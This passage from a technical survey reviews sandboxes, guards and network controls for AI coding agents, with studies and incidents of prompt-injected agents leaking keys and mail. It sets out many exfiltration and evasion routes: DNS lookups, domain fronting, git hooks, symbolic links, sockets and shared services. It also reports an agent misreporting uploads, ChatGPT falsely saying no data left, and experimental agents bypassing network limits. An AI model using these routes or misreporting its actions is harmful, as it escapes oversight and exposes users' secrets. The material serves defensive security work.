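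A strong guard can catch misuse that a sandbox would permit. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a guard called SEAgent, which tracks the path information takes between agents and tools and applies rules to that path. No attack succeeded against it in their tests on two standard prompt-injection suites. But they assume that the tools are trustworthy. If such a guard approves a read of `project/notes.txt`, and the file tool then follows a link to Ana's key, the error happens after the guard has finished its check.

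Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured what each layer adds. They gave a small open model coding tasks, some of which contained injected instructions, and checked the resulting files and the messages that reached their test servers. Their sandbox had no network access, so in the combined design a program on the host sent any upload the guard had approved. The table gives results from a pilot and a larger set of tasks, with two runs of each task.

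| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with uploads sent by the host | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

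The sandbox alone prevented all the harm, but every ordinary task that needed an upload failed. Adding the guard and the host's delivery program restored the uploads but also reopened the route the sandbox had closed, and some of the harm returned because the guard approved the address and ignored the secret in the message.

In a separate test, the sandbox stopped an attack that the guard missed. The injected instruction was to change a protected file through an alias, a different path to the same file. The guard compared the path's text with its list of protected names and approved the write, so the file changed in both attack runs. In the sandboxed configurations, the write failed because the mount was read-only.

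Singh and Srinivasa saw the same pattern with two existing products. With SafeAgents, a guard that uses a scanner and a model acting as judge, 4 of 8 scorable attack runs caused harm. With OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, none of 12 did. When both were used without delivery by the host, none of 9 did, so the guard added no visible protection, although the samples are too small to rule out a benefit.

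### Which layer refused?

They warn that counting refusals in a log can be a misleading way to evaluate a sandbox. In the main experiments, the harness also checked the text of a path before passing the call to the sandbox, and it logged its own refusals as the sandbox's. Someone reading the log would credit the read-only mount with refusals that came from a text comparison, which a link can evade. Only an attack that passes the text check, such as the alias write, tests the mount.

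In the runs with SafeAgents, 18 tool calls reached the model acting as judge, and the system blocked all of them. It blocked 12 of these by default because the judge had returned no usable verdict. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the inputs, the same 12 failed because the judge reached its 256-token limit before finishing an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge gave a clear verdict to block all 18. Singh and Srinivasa left the affected runs out of the results instead of counting them as successes.

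A defence can also look effective when the attack would have failed without it. In one of their tasks, the model ignored the injected instruction even with no controls, so a score of zero with the sandbox on is not evidence that the sandbox works. Commey avoids this problem because all his attacks work against an unrestricted agent. The agent's own reports also need checking. In another experiment, the agent reported publishing four uploads that the delivery program had rejected.

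Singh and Srinivasa used one model, attacks that did not adapt to the defences, and tasks they wrote themselves. They calculate that 0 harmful runs out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on tasks like theirs. Their results are better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do.

### Airlock: a separate virtual machine

ZTAC and OpenShell rely on an operating system kernel to keep the agent away from whatever enforces the limits, so an agent that took over the kernel could switch the limits off. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) responds to cases in which AI agents escaped from containers and virtual machines. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the program that enforces the policy in another. The processor and its firmware keep each virtual machine's memory private, even from the computer's main operating system.

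Suppose Ana's project were in the agent's machine and the agent asked for `notes.txt`:

1. The agent's kernel sends the request through memory that only the two machines share.
2. A program in the second machine, the Airlock machine, checks the request against the file policy.
3. The program resolves the path within the one directory that it exports to the agent, without following links that lead out, and opens the file.
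4. It returns the contents through the shared memory.

This is confine-during-access, but the confinement no longer depends on the agent's kernel. A hostile kernel can send any request, but it cannot make the program on the other side open Ana's key if the key is outside the exported directory. In the prototype, that directory is also on its own disk partition, so it cannot contain hard links to files outside it.

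The policy for individual files within the directory looks less secure because it applies different rules to different users of the agent's machine, and the agent's kernel supplies the user's identity with each request. A compromised kernel could presumably send the identity of a user with broader access. Abdollahi and colleagues note that these identities are only claims, but do not discuss this attack. Ana would be safer keeping a secret out of the exported directory than relying on a rule to protect it there.

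Network connections also go through the Airlock machine. It holds the real passwords and access tokens, gives the agent fake ones, and swaps in the real ones only in requests to approved addresses. It sends records of file accesses and connections to an append-only ledger on a remote service. A new encrypted web connection waits until its record is stored. The machine sends file records about every two seconds, so an attacker who took it over could destroy only the last few seconds of unsent records.

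### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues ran the OpenClaw agent on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock. Without it, the agent used OpenShell in a single virtual machine.

| Measure | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Part spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Average time per task with the remote ledger | Not applicable | 95.0 s |

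Local work took a third longer, but tasks took only 7% longer overall because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger added about 4% more, mainly because each of roughly 15 connections per task was delayed by a quarter of a second. These figures are noisy. On tasks that mostly used the disk, the agent finished sooner with Airlock, apparently because it happened to take fewer steps. The benchmark did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

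In separate tests, most file operations were no more than 14% slower. Small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long, and the rate of bulk data transfer between the two machines was 51% to 70% lower than over a connection inside one machine.

No processor with the Arm security feature that Airlock needs was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote the paper. They measured Airlock's speed on an inexpensive board that imitates the feature in software, and used an emulator to check that the design works. They expect real hardware to be faster, but nobody can confirm that yet.

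The paper also contains no attack experiment comparable to Commey's. Its security argument is based on Airlock's design and assumes that the hardware, the firmware and the whole Airlock machine work correctly. That machine runs a full Linux kernel and several thousand lines of new code, some of which handles requests from a potentially hostile agent. Timing and other covert channels remain possible.

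Airlock would be far more protection than Ana needs against the poisoned README, because a kernel sandbox that hides her key already stops the theft. It makes more sense for a company that runs highly capable agents unattended, because an attack on the kernel is a realistic threat there and a reliable record of events would justify a few extra seconds per task.

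## Which tool calls do today's agent sandboxes leave uncovered?

A kernel sandbox can protect Ana's key only from programs that run inside it. Today's coding agents generally run shell commands in a sandbox, but many of their other tool calls run outside it with the user's full permissions.

### Why Anthropic added a sandbox

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. People who approve many requests may stop reading them, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox in which commands can run without approval, as long as they write only to the project and connect only to approved servers. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

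That figure counts interruptions, and the announcement has no matching figure for harmful actions. Fewer prompts also mean a person looks at fewer actions, so safety depends more on the sandbox boundary.

Anthropic also wrote that a compromised Claude Code could no longer steal SSH keys. But according to its later guide, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including `~/.ssh`, unless the user denies those paths. This is the same gap as in Zed's defaults, where a script can read Ana's key but cannot send it out directly.

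### Claude Code and Codex compared

The table compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when both run on the user's own machine. The Codex column comes from OpenAI's *Sandbox* and *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026. Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, such as after each edit.

| Event | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a shell command, which may start other programs | Inside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
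| The agent uses a built-in file tool | Outside, under permission rules | Inside, according to OpenAI |
| The agent calls an MCP server | The server runs outside | Codex asks for approval if the tool declares side effects |
| The harness runs a hook | Outside | Not part of OpenAI's description |
| The sandbox blocks a command | The model may ask to run it outside | The model may ask to run it outside |
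| The sandbox cannot start | Warns, then runs commands without it | Warns at start-up |

In Claude Code, the harness itself reads and edits files, checking each request against the permission rules before carrying it out. As of November 2026, Anthropic still listed the file tools, MCP servers and hooks as running directly on the host. When the model controls the screen, it also does so on the user's real desktop.

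OpenAI's position on file tools is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI writes that the sandbox covers the commands Codex starts, "not just" its built-in file operations. Anthropic says something similar about its own file tools in its guide, but explains further down that they bypass the sandbox. Ana would have to test Codex's file tools to be sure.

Codex always asks for approval before running an MCP tool that is labeled destructive. The server supplies that label, so the safeguard depends on the server's developers labeling tools honestly and carefully.

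A command can also run outside the sandbox with permission. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to rerun it outside, and Ana has to approve. A prompt-injected agent could trigger a block on purpose to make the request look like a fix for a technical problem. Codex can send such requests to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI says this changes who reviews a request but does not widen the sandbox. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

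Claude Code's sandbox *fails open*. If it cannot run, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code warns the user and runs commands unprotected. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex on Linux looks for bubblewrap, falls back to a bundled helper and warns if neither will work. OpenAI's description does not cover what happens to commands after that warning, so operators should check.

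### A file that the compiler may read

Ana can hide her private key from everything the agent starts, because nothing in her project needs it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the compiler has to open files that the agent should not read. Roy runs Claude Code on a fluid-flow simulator, some of whose source files contain unpublished or licensed models of materials and chemical reactions. The agent edits the program, builds it and reads the compiler's error messages. If the agent reads the protected files, their contents go to the model's provider.

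Roy had four mechanisms to work with:

- The *container* sets the agent's user account and the directories it can see.
- The *permission rules* match the text of a command or a path.
- The *sandbox* matches a path.
- The *instruction file*, which the model reads at the start of a session, can state the rule in full but cannot enforce it.

Roy listed fifteen routes a protected file's contents could take to reach the model. The container blocks none of them, because the protected files are inside the project it has to expose. The table groups the routes by which of the other two enforcement mechanisms covers them.

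| Covered by | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox (2) | A command that prints the file; a command that prints it in an encoded form |
| Sandbox only (7) | A short script that opens the file; the shell's own file reading; a file descriptor opened earlier; a symbolic link; one command's output fed to another as a file; a forbidden program reached by a different path; a forbidden program started through the system's program loader |
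| Permission rules only (1) | The harness's built-in file tool |
| Neither (5) | The compiler, asked to print the source instead of compiling it; a build step that prints the file; an old copy in Git's history; an MCP server; a hook |

The sandbox does better with shell commands because it applies its rules to the file a command opens. The compiler and build tools can still read protected files because Roy had to exempt them. Git reads a stored copy from its own database, so it never opens the protected path. MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox.

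Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes, the direct and the encoded read, using a decoy copy, and the harness refused both. The other entries rest on the rule set, Anthropic's documentation and Roy's reasoning, and no second person checked them. Each row stands for a class of routes, so the counts do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

### Why a longer list does not help

Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although it protected the same two paths throughout. The four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names. Most of the routes in the table do not depend on a missing name, so this decline does not show that the list is nearly complete. The last revision added 30 rules because fifteen commands were forbidden for the protected directory but not for the single protected file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected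 paths.

The rules also interfered with ordinary work. Over seven weeks, the harness refused 64 commands, in 54 cases rejecting a whole chain of commands because of one part. Roy attributes at least four of the refusals to the protected files. Most of the others came from rules against deleting things or leaving the permitted area.

A better rule would depend on which program is reading, but the agent can start the compiler itself. ActPlane, a 2026 system Roy discusses, tracks which process started which. If its rule bars the agent and everything the agent starts, the compiler cannot read the protected files and the build fails. If the rule exempts the compiler, the agent can run it and read what it prints. This is the *confused deputy* problem, in which a trusted program does something on behalf of a program that is not allowed to do it directly.

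As a remedy, Roy proposes a broker. A second user account owns the protected files and the build instructions. The agent can only ask that account to build a particular version of its code, and it receives a filtered reply. Protection then depends on the filter, because an error message can quote a protected line, and the compiled program contains the models' numerical constants. If the filter removes the error messages, the agent can't use them to fix its code. Roy recommends the broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code that the agent edits.

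Ana's case is easier, but the risk in Roy's study applies to her too. A command exempted from the sandbox can read anything her account can, so if she exempts a compiler to get a build working, the agent could use it to print her key.

Roy also found limits in other products. GitHub can exclude chosen files from Copilot's suggestions, but not in Copilot's command-line tool or in agent mode in code editors. Cursor warns that its ignore file does not stop the agent's terminal or MCP tools from reading the listed files.

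### Files that run later

An attack can also succeed without any tool call crossing the sandbox boundary. Suppose the poisoned README leads Ana's agent to write a script in her project's Git hooks folder, which the sandbox allows. When Ana later commits her work, Git runs the script automatically, outside the sandbox and with her permissions.

Git's configuration can name programs to run. Editors can run tasks defined in a project file, and opening a terminal runs the shell's start-up files. The harness loads hooks, permission rules and MCP servers from settings files. In Commey's tests, all eight attacks of this kind succeeded against an ordinary command sandbox.

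Vendors therefore make some paths read-only even inside a writable project. Codex protects `.git` and, when they exist, its own directories, `.codex` and `.agents`. If `.codex` is missing at the start, the agent may be able to create it, as with the missing settings file in Claude Code.

Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that can put all of Claude Code inside the boundary. At the top of the project, the runtime blocks writes to Git's hooks, Git's configuration, the MCP settings, shell start-up files and Claude Code's custom commands and agents. How far this protection extends depends on the operating system:

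- *On macOS*, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so the protection also covers repositories that the agent creates or downloads during the session.
- *On Linux*, it builds its list once, at launch. The list covers the top of the project reliably and makes a shallow search for other repositories inside it. It does not cover anything that the session creates afterwards, such as a freshly cloned repository.

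Anthropic recommends that after an unattended run, users review every path they left writable and, on Linux, everything the session created.

Ana's approval of a hook may not cover the script that the hook runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which catalogues 30 design decisions for harnesses with tests for each, recommends that nothing in a folder run or grant permissions until the user trusts the folder. It also recommends tying each approved hook to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the approved text changes. But if the hash covers only the hook's settings, an agent could rewrite the script they name without changing the hash. Joshi lists this as an open problem.

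A list of protected names can't cover the project's ordinary code, because the agent's job is to write that code and Ana will eventually run it. A harmful line in a test file takes effect when she runs the tests in her own terminal. To reduce this risk, she can run the tests in the agent's sandbox or read the changes first.

### Sockets to privileged services

A Unix socket is a file system entry through which programs on one machine exchange messages. A confined program that can connect to a socket can send requests to the program at the other end, which may have far more access, to act on its behalf.

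Docker is the clearest example. Its background service normally runs as administrator and can start a container with the host's entire disk attached. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the host.

A similar problem applies to Ana's key. Many developers use an SSH agent, a small program that keeps unlocked keys in memory and uses them to log in on behalf of other programs. Joshi points out that a command can reach such a program through its socket without reading any file. Even if the sandbox hid Ana's key file completely, an injected script could still use the key if it could reach both the socket and her employer's server. The script could not copy the key, so its access would end when the socket became unavailable.

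Whether Claude Code can block these sockets depends on the platform. On Linux it needs an optional component, so Ana could have a working file sandbox that leaves the sockets open. Codex's managed network mode blocks all Unix sockets except those the user lists.

Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic's guide suggests adding them to the list of commands that run outside it. Then only the permission rules control access to one of the most powerful services on the machine. A separate virtual machine with its own Docker service, which Anthropic also lists as an option, is much safer.

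### Closing the gaps

The most complete remedy is to run the whole harness inside the boundary, along with its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic says users should always do this when they turn off permission prompts. They can use the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

The boundary still needs careful configuration. Claude Code has to write to its own configuration directory, so Ana must deny writes to the settings there that could add hooks or MCP servers. Otherwise, a session could add one that runs unsandboxed the next time Claude Code is launched normally. She should also install the runtime somewhere the agent cannot write, or the agent could replace it. A container protects only what is outside it, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside, including the Codex login, if the agent runs there without further limits.

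Some tool calls fall outside any local boundary. In its Agents API, a service for building agents, OpenAI distinguishes MCP connections that start in the customer's environment from those that start in OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's machines would not cover the second kind.

If Ana keeps Claude Code's command sandbox, she can still tighten it:

- Make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox, and turn off retries outside it.
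- Deny reads of her key through a permission rule. Claude Code also applies such rules to sandboxed commands, whereas a read limit in the sandbox settings does not bind the file tool.
- Keep the list of exempted commands short. An organisation cannot fully enforce this, because developers can always add entries of their own.
- Remove passwords and access tokens from the environment variables, which sandboxed commands otherwise inherit.

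MCP servers and hooks remain outside even with these settings, so she should install only those she would trust with her whole account.

### Probes that ought to fail

A missing boundary rarely causes an error. The agent works normally, perhaps better than before, because nothing blocks it. To find the gap, an operator has to try something the boundary should prevent.

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, builds this into an open-source agent called OpenParallax. It runs the model's side of the harness in a confined process and leaves all file and network actions to a separate program, the engine. Before the first request to the model, the confined process tries four things that should be impossible:

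1. Write a file to the host's disk.
2. Read a file that is known to exist on the host.
3. Connect to an unauthorised address.
4. Reach the engine's process through `/proc`.

If any attempt succeeds, OpenParallax does not start. It also logs the results, so an investigator can see the state of the sandbox at the time of an incident.

Like Commey's attacks, each probe needs a run without the sandbox to confirm that it can succeed, because a network probe fails on an offline machine even if the sandbox doesn't block it.

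The probes also test only the process that runs them. In OpenParallax, the engine opens files for the model and must decide which requests to accept. Fokou tested that decision separately by sending 280 attack cases straight to the engine, as if the model were already compromised. The default settings blocked 98.9% of them. The engine relies partly on pattern matching and on models that classify requests, so that figure is a filter's success rate on one set of attacks. Ana can't use it to judge whether the sandbox around the confined process is working.

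### SaltBench and the planted marker

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) describes how good probes can miss a large gap in a sandbox. The benchmark measures the overhead of requiring a coding agent to also specify and verify its code. Its results would be worthless if the agent could read the hidden tests or reference solutions, so Hickey blocked network access and reads of sensitive directories with the harness's sandbox. Five probes ran before each experiment, which started only if all of them passed.

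The harness's own file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox. Hickey had not set any permission rules for it either, so in the early experiments nothing stopped the agent from using it to open the forbidden files. The probe for reading credentials had passed because it tried only the shell and a program started from code, both of which the sandbox covered. In the records, that pass looked as though it applied to every way the agent could read files.

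Hickey confirmed the gap with a planted marker, a recognisable piece of text in a file that the agent should not be able to read:

| Controls | Result |
|---|---|
| Sandbox only | The marker appeared in the agent's final message |
| Sandbox and permission rules for the file tool | The agent reported that it could not read the file, and the marker appeared nowhere in the record |

To close the gap, Hickey generated the file tool's rules from the same list as the sandbox's rules, which turned 11 protected paths into 132 rules.

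In 278 recorded sessions from one part of the project, the agent never called its file tool on a forbidden path. Hickey treats this as evidence of how the agents behaved and does not claim that anything would have stopped them from making such a call. No attacker was steering those agents either, whereas a poisoned README could name a forbidden file directly.

In a separate incident, the program that checked the agents' proofs ran unconfined until Hickey searched its file. A comment in the code described a sandbox, but no code created one.

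### A list of tests

Joshi's catalogue supplies tests that go beyond opening a forbidden file. Many of them address a weakness of rules that match paths, because a file can become readable when it gets another name. For each protected path, a sandboxed shell should try to:

- read the path;
- rename it, and rename the directory above it;
- create a file there, or move one in, even if nothing exists at that path yet;
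- make a symbolic link, a hard link and a socket.

Other tests cover the rest of the harness. Joshi would give a hidden path, written three ways, to every tool that accepts a path, in every permission mode. Each tool should refuse or ask. The agent should not be able to change the file that stores the user's standing approvals with either a file tool or a shell command. A marker in an environment variable with a secret-looking name should not reach any command. Ana could add one marker file for each MCP server and hook, since neither of Claude Code's mechanisms covered those routes in Roy's table.

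Tests should also cover ordinary work. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files and passed a security review, but then stopped an agent in a subfolder from reading a settings file that the project needed. Developers who encounter such failures may well switch the protection off.

The list comes from building one desktop harness, Crewroom, and trying ten others. Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to Crewroom, which met 11 items, failed 14, and was not tested on the other 5. It failed the item on hiding credentials from every tool, and Joshi did not run the renaming and linking tests in that assessment. The list therefore gives Ana good questions to ask about a harness, but there is little evidence yet about how many harnesses would pass.

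On Codex, she can start with a built-in command that runs any program she chooses in the sandbox. This tests only the shell route, so she also needs to ask the agent to open a marker file with its other tools. She should repeat the tests after each update, because an update can change which tools the sandbox covers.

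## How can data leave a sandbox whose network is restricted?

By default, a script in Claude Code's or Zed's sandbox can read Ana's private key, so only the network limits keep the key from the attacker. Those limits usually have gaps, because an agent may need to download packages, read web pages or push code, and a prompt-injected agent can use any of these to send out the key.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

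Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out Ana's SSH keys. Without file limits, it could change a file that runs outside the sandbox, such as her shell start-up file, and reach the network that way.

File limits also can't hide sensitive data that the agent needs for its task. Ana can hide her key, but the agent has to read her employer's source code to summarise it, so only the network limits can keep that code from leaving the sandbox.

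### A proxy outside the sandbox

In the usual design, the sandbox has no network connection of its own. A proxy, which is a program that makes connections on behalf of others, runs outside the sandbox and admits only named hosts. In Claude Code it works like this:

1. A sandboxed command asks to connect to a host, such as a site that distributes software libraries. On Linux, a small relay program carries the request out to the proxy.
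2. The proxy compares the host's name with the list of approved names.
3. If the name is not on the list, Claude Code asks Ana. Her organisation can choose a setting that refuses such hosts without asking.
4. If the host is acceptable, the proxy connects to it and passes data in both directions.

A hostile script can't bypass the proxy, because the sandbox has no other network connection. This is much stronger than configuring programs to use a proxy, since a script could ignore that setting. The weaker part is the list of approved hosts, which tends to grow because Ana can approve a host permanently.

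Claude Code's built-in proxy also cannot read most web traffic, because that traffic is encrypted with TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, and the proxy does not decrypt it. The proxy has the host name that the program gave, and it could measure the amount and timing of the traffic. It cannot detect which page the program requested, whether the program was downloading or uploading, or what it sent.

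Checking host names has the same weakness as checking file paths, because the name the proxy approves may not lead where it appears to. Large hosting networks serve many websites from the same machines, so a program can give the proxy the name of an approved site and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns about this technique, called *domain fronting*. Some networks reject mismatched names, but the proxy can't control that.

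An organisation can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again for the destination host. Programs in the sandbox must then accept the proxy's certificate, and some accept only certificates from their own list. The proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

Anthropic notes that any design that allows outgoing traffic can still leak data the agent can read. For example, on its page about the Claude Code sandbox, it warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a way out. On the same page, Anthropic also claims that a compromised Claude Code cannot send data to servers an attacker controls, but the warning is more accurate.

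### Leaks through name lookup

Computers connect to numeric addresses, so a program first has to find the address for a host name. It does this through the Domain Name System (DNS):

1. The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names.
2. If the resolver doesn't already know the answer, it asks the name server for that domain, which the domain's owner controls.
3. The name server receives the full name and returns an address.

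An attacker who owns a domain can therefore see the names under it that other people look up. If a script puts a secret in such a name, the secret reaches the attacker at step 3, even if the sandbox blocks the connection that would normally follow. The attacker can send instructions back in the reply. A host name can have up to 253 characters, and about 50 letters and digits can encode 256 bits, so a single lookup could carry Ana's key.

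OpenAI had blocked direct connections from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, but data could still leave through domain name (DNS) lookups, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). After a user entered one malicious prompt, perhaps copied from a website that presented it as a productivity trick, any later message in the conversation could leak.

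The researchers also built the attack into a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. The user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, and ChatGPT said it had not.

ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a customised version sends data to an outside service. Here it required no approval, because the model treated its code environment as unable to send data out. An approval step on the official route doesn't cover a route the designers overlooked, and the model's assurance is not evidence that no such route exists. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026.

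### AWS AgentCore and the meaning of "sandbox"

Two security teams independently found the same gap in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs code in Firecracker virtual machines, and AWS had described its "sandbox" network mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". But code inside could look up any public domain name, and the virtual machine's strong isolation did not stop data from leaking through those lookups.

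BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives a timeline:

- *1 September 2025.* BeyondTrust reports the flaw, and AWS reproduces it three days later.
- *1 November.* AWS deploys a fix, but by 17 November it has withdrawn it "due to other factors".
- *23 December.* AWS decides not to fix the flaw and to change the documentation instead.
- *16 March 2026.* BeyondTrust publishes its findings.
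- *15 April.* AWS closes the route after all.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the flaw on 17 November 2025. Its researchers had noticed that the virtual machine held a web address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's storage service. Such an upload needs a name lookup, so they tried looking up an unrelated public name, which also worked.

AWS said in a public statement that the service was operating as expected because code in sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach S3. It recommended that anyone who needs complete isolation use VPC mode, in which the customer supplies and configures a private network. The documentation now describes sandbox mode as having limited external access.

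AWS's explanation justifies looking up Amazon's own domain names, but not other domains. The April fix seems to have restricted lookups accordingly. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the service's modes on 26 April and found that sandbox mode could look up only Amazon's domain names. The test of VPC mode used a private network with no route to the internet.

| Network mode | Connections to outside hosts | Lookups of outside names |
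|---|---|---|
| Public | Worked | Worked |
| Sandbox | Only S3 | Failed |
| VPC | Failed | **Worked** |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | Failed | Failed |

The mode that AWS recommended for complete isolation was still open to the same kind of leak. By default, a private network on AWS uses Amazon's DNS resolver, which looks up any domain name it receives. Gebala closed the gap with two rules in AWS's DNS firewall, one allowing Amazon's names and one blocking all others. AWS had mentioned this firewall to Unit 42, but customers have to set it up themselves. Gebala did not run a name server to receive leaked data, so his test shows that the lookups left the private network's control but not that a secret arrived.

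Gebala's account suggests that AWS had tightened sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April, but BeyondTrust dates the change to 15 April. BeyondTrust's date is more reliable because the company was in contact with AWS and Gebala's only test came later.

How much an attacker could steal depended on what the code was allowed to read. BeyondTrust found that the default role (a set of permissions) in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. Unit 42 adds that customers often grant broad permissions because they trust the sandbox label.

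### Shared internal services

A sandbox can also leak data through a service that its operator considers internal. ChatGPT's containers sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service instead of the internet. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach this service.

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which reports that a package storage service connected ChatGPT containers belonging to different accounts. The service let users attach short notes, called properties, to stored packages. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the login details in each container allowed it to write these notes as well as read them. A container could therefore leave a note that another account's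 container could read.

In the demonstration, the attacker left an instruction in a note. The victim's ChatGPT session read the note, fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result in another note. It also answered the victim's visible question as usual. No data passed through an outside server, so a control on internet traffic would not have stopped the leak.

The attack depended on the victim's actions. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways it could begin: the victim pasted a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation that contained one, or used a customised ChatGPT with one hidden in its settings. The victim must also have connected an app that held data worth stealing. OpenAI has shut down the package service involved, but Check Point warns that other platforms may have the same design,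 as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports.

In Lampson's terms, the notes were a storage channel, and they support Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about mechanisms that users share. OpenAI separately disclosed in 2026 that some of its experimental agents had bypassed network restrictions during internal tests.

A package service can leak data even if nobody can write to it. Many such services fetch a package from a public site when someone first requests it. If the service forwards requests for names it doesn't recognise, a script can hide data in the name of a nonexistent package, just as it can in a host name. The service should therefore reject requests for unknown packages instead of forwarding them.

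### Destinations on the approved list

Suppose Ana approves `github.com` so that her agent can fetch and push code. The attacker can also have a GitHub account, and a proxy that checks only host names can't distinguish a push to Ana's repository from an upload to the attacker's.

AgentCore has this problem with S3. Sandbox mode needs S3 access to be useful, but AWS cannot know in advance which storage buckets (containers for files) a customer's code should reach, and anyone can create a bucket. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* therefore recommends VPC mode even without the lookup problem, because the customer can then attach a policy that permits only the buckets the code needs. Gebala also noticed the S3 route but did not test it end to end.

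Both attacks that got past ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to an approved address. Data can also leak through an approved address without an attacker. In September, the company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, where they had been exposed during AI-assisted code reviews, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). An allowlist would not have prevented this at any organisation whose coding agent was meant to use GitHub.

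Some approved services will contact other hosts on request. Check Point Research showed that the AI assistants Grok and Microsoft Copilot could act as relays by fetching an attacker-controlled web address and returning the reply. A sandbox that allows access to such an assistant indirectly allows access to every site the assistant will visit. Translation sites and link-preview services may pose the same risk.

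### Read-only web access

A designer might let the agent read web pages but not submit forms or upload files. This helps protect the websites, but the agent can still leak the user's data. To read a page, the agent has to send its address, which can include text that the agent chose. If an attacker runs the website, any secret in the address reaches them with the request.

In 2025, the security firm Radware demonstrated such a leak, which it named ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent collect personal details from the user's mailbox and send them to an outside server. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's own firewall could not detect them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*. Ana's proxy likewise cannot control a web tool that runs on the model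 provider's machines.

A stricter rule lets the agent open only the exact addresses that Ana typed or that appeared on a page it has already read. The agent can no longer write a secret into an address, but it can still choose which link to follow. If the attacker's page offers 1,024 links and the attacker sees which one the agent opens, each choice reveals up to 10 bits, so 26 choices would be enough for Ana's key. This method is slow, and repeated visits to one site would look odd in a log, but a rule about the form of an address can't prevent it.

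The agent's final answer can also trigger a network request. If the harness displays images from the web, an image address in the answer makes Ana's own application contact the image's server from outside the sandbox. The harness should not load remote images automatically.

### Moving name lookup out of the agent's reach

The sandbox needs no access to a resolver if the proxy looks up names on its behalf. The proxy has to check each name against the list before looking it up. If it looks the name up first and then refuses the connection, the name has already reached the attacker's server.

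An entry that covers every name under a domain weakens this defence, because the script can still choose the first part of the name, and whoever runs the name server for that part of the domain will receive it. This matters little if Ana's employer owns the domain, but it matters more on a hosting platform whose customers control their own subdomains.

Alternatively, the harness can look up the approved names before any untrusted code runs and give the sandbox a fixed table of addresses, so the sandbox performs no lookups. However, large services change their addresses often, so a long session may lose its connection. If the harness enforces the limit by address, it also admits every other site that shares an approved address.

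In either design, the program that checks an address should connect to that same address without another lookup, as Sandlock's supervisor does. Otherwise, the domain's owner can change its answer between the two lookups, which would recreate the TOCTOU race with host names instead of file names. A proxy should also refuse names that resolve to private addresses, such as the address of a database on Ana's office network.

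### Rules on host, method and path

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply narrower rules, such as letting the agent download from a package site but not publish there, or push to only one repository. This closes most of the gap that a broad allowlist entry such as `github.com` leaves.

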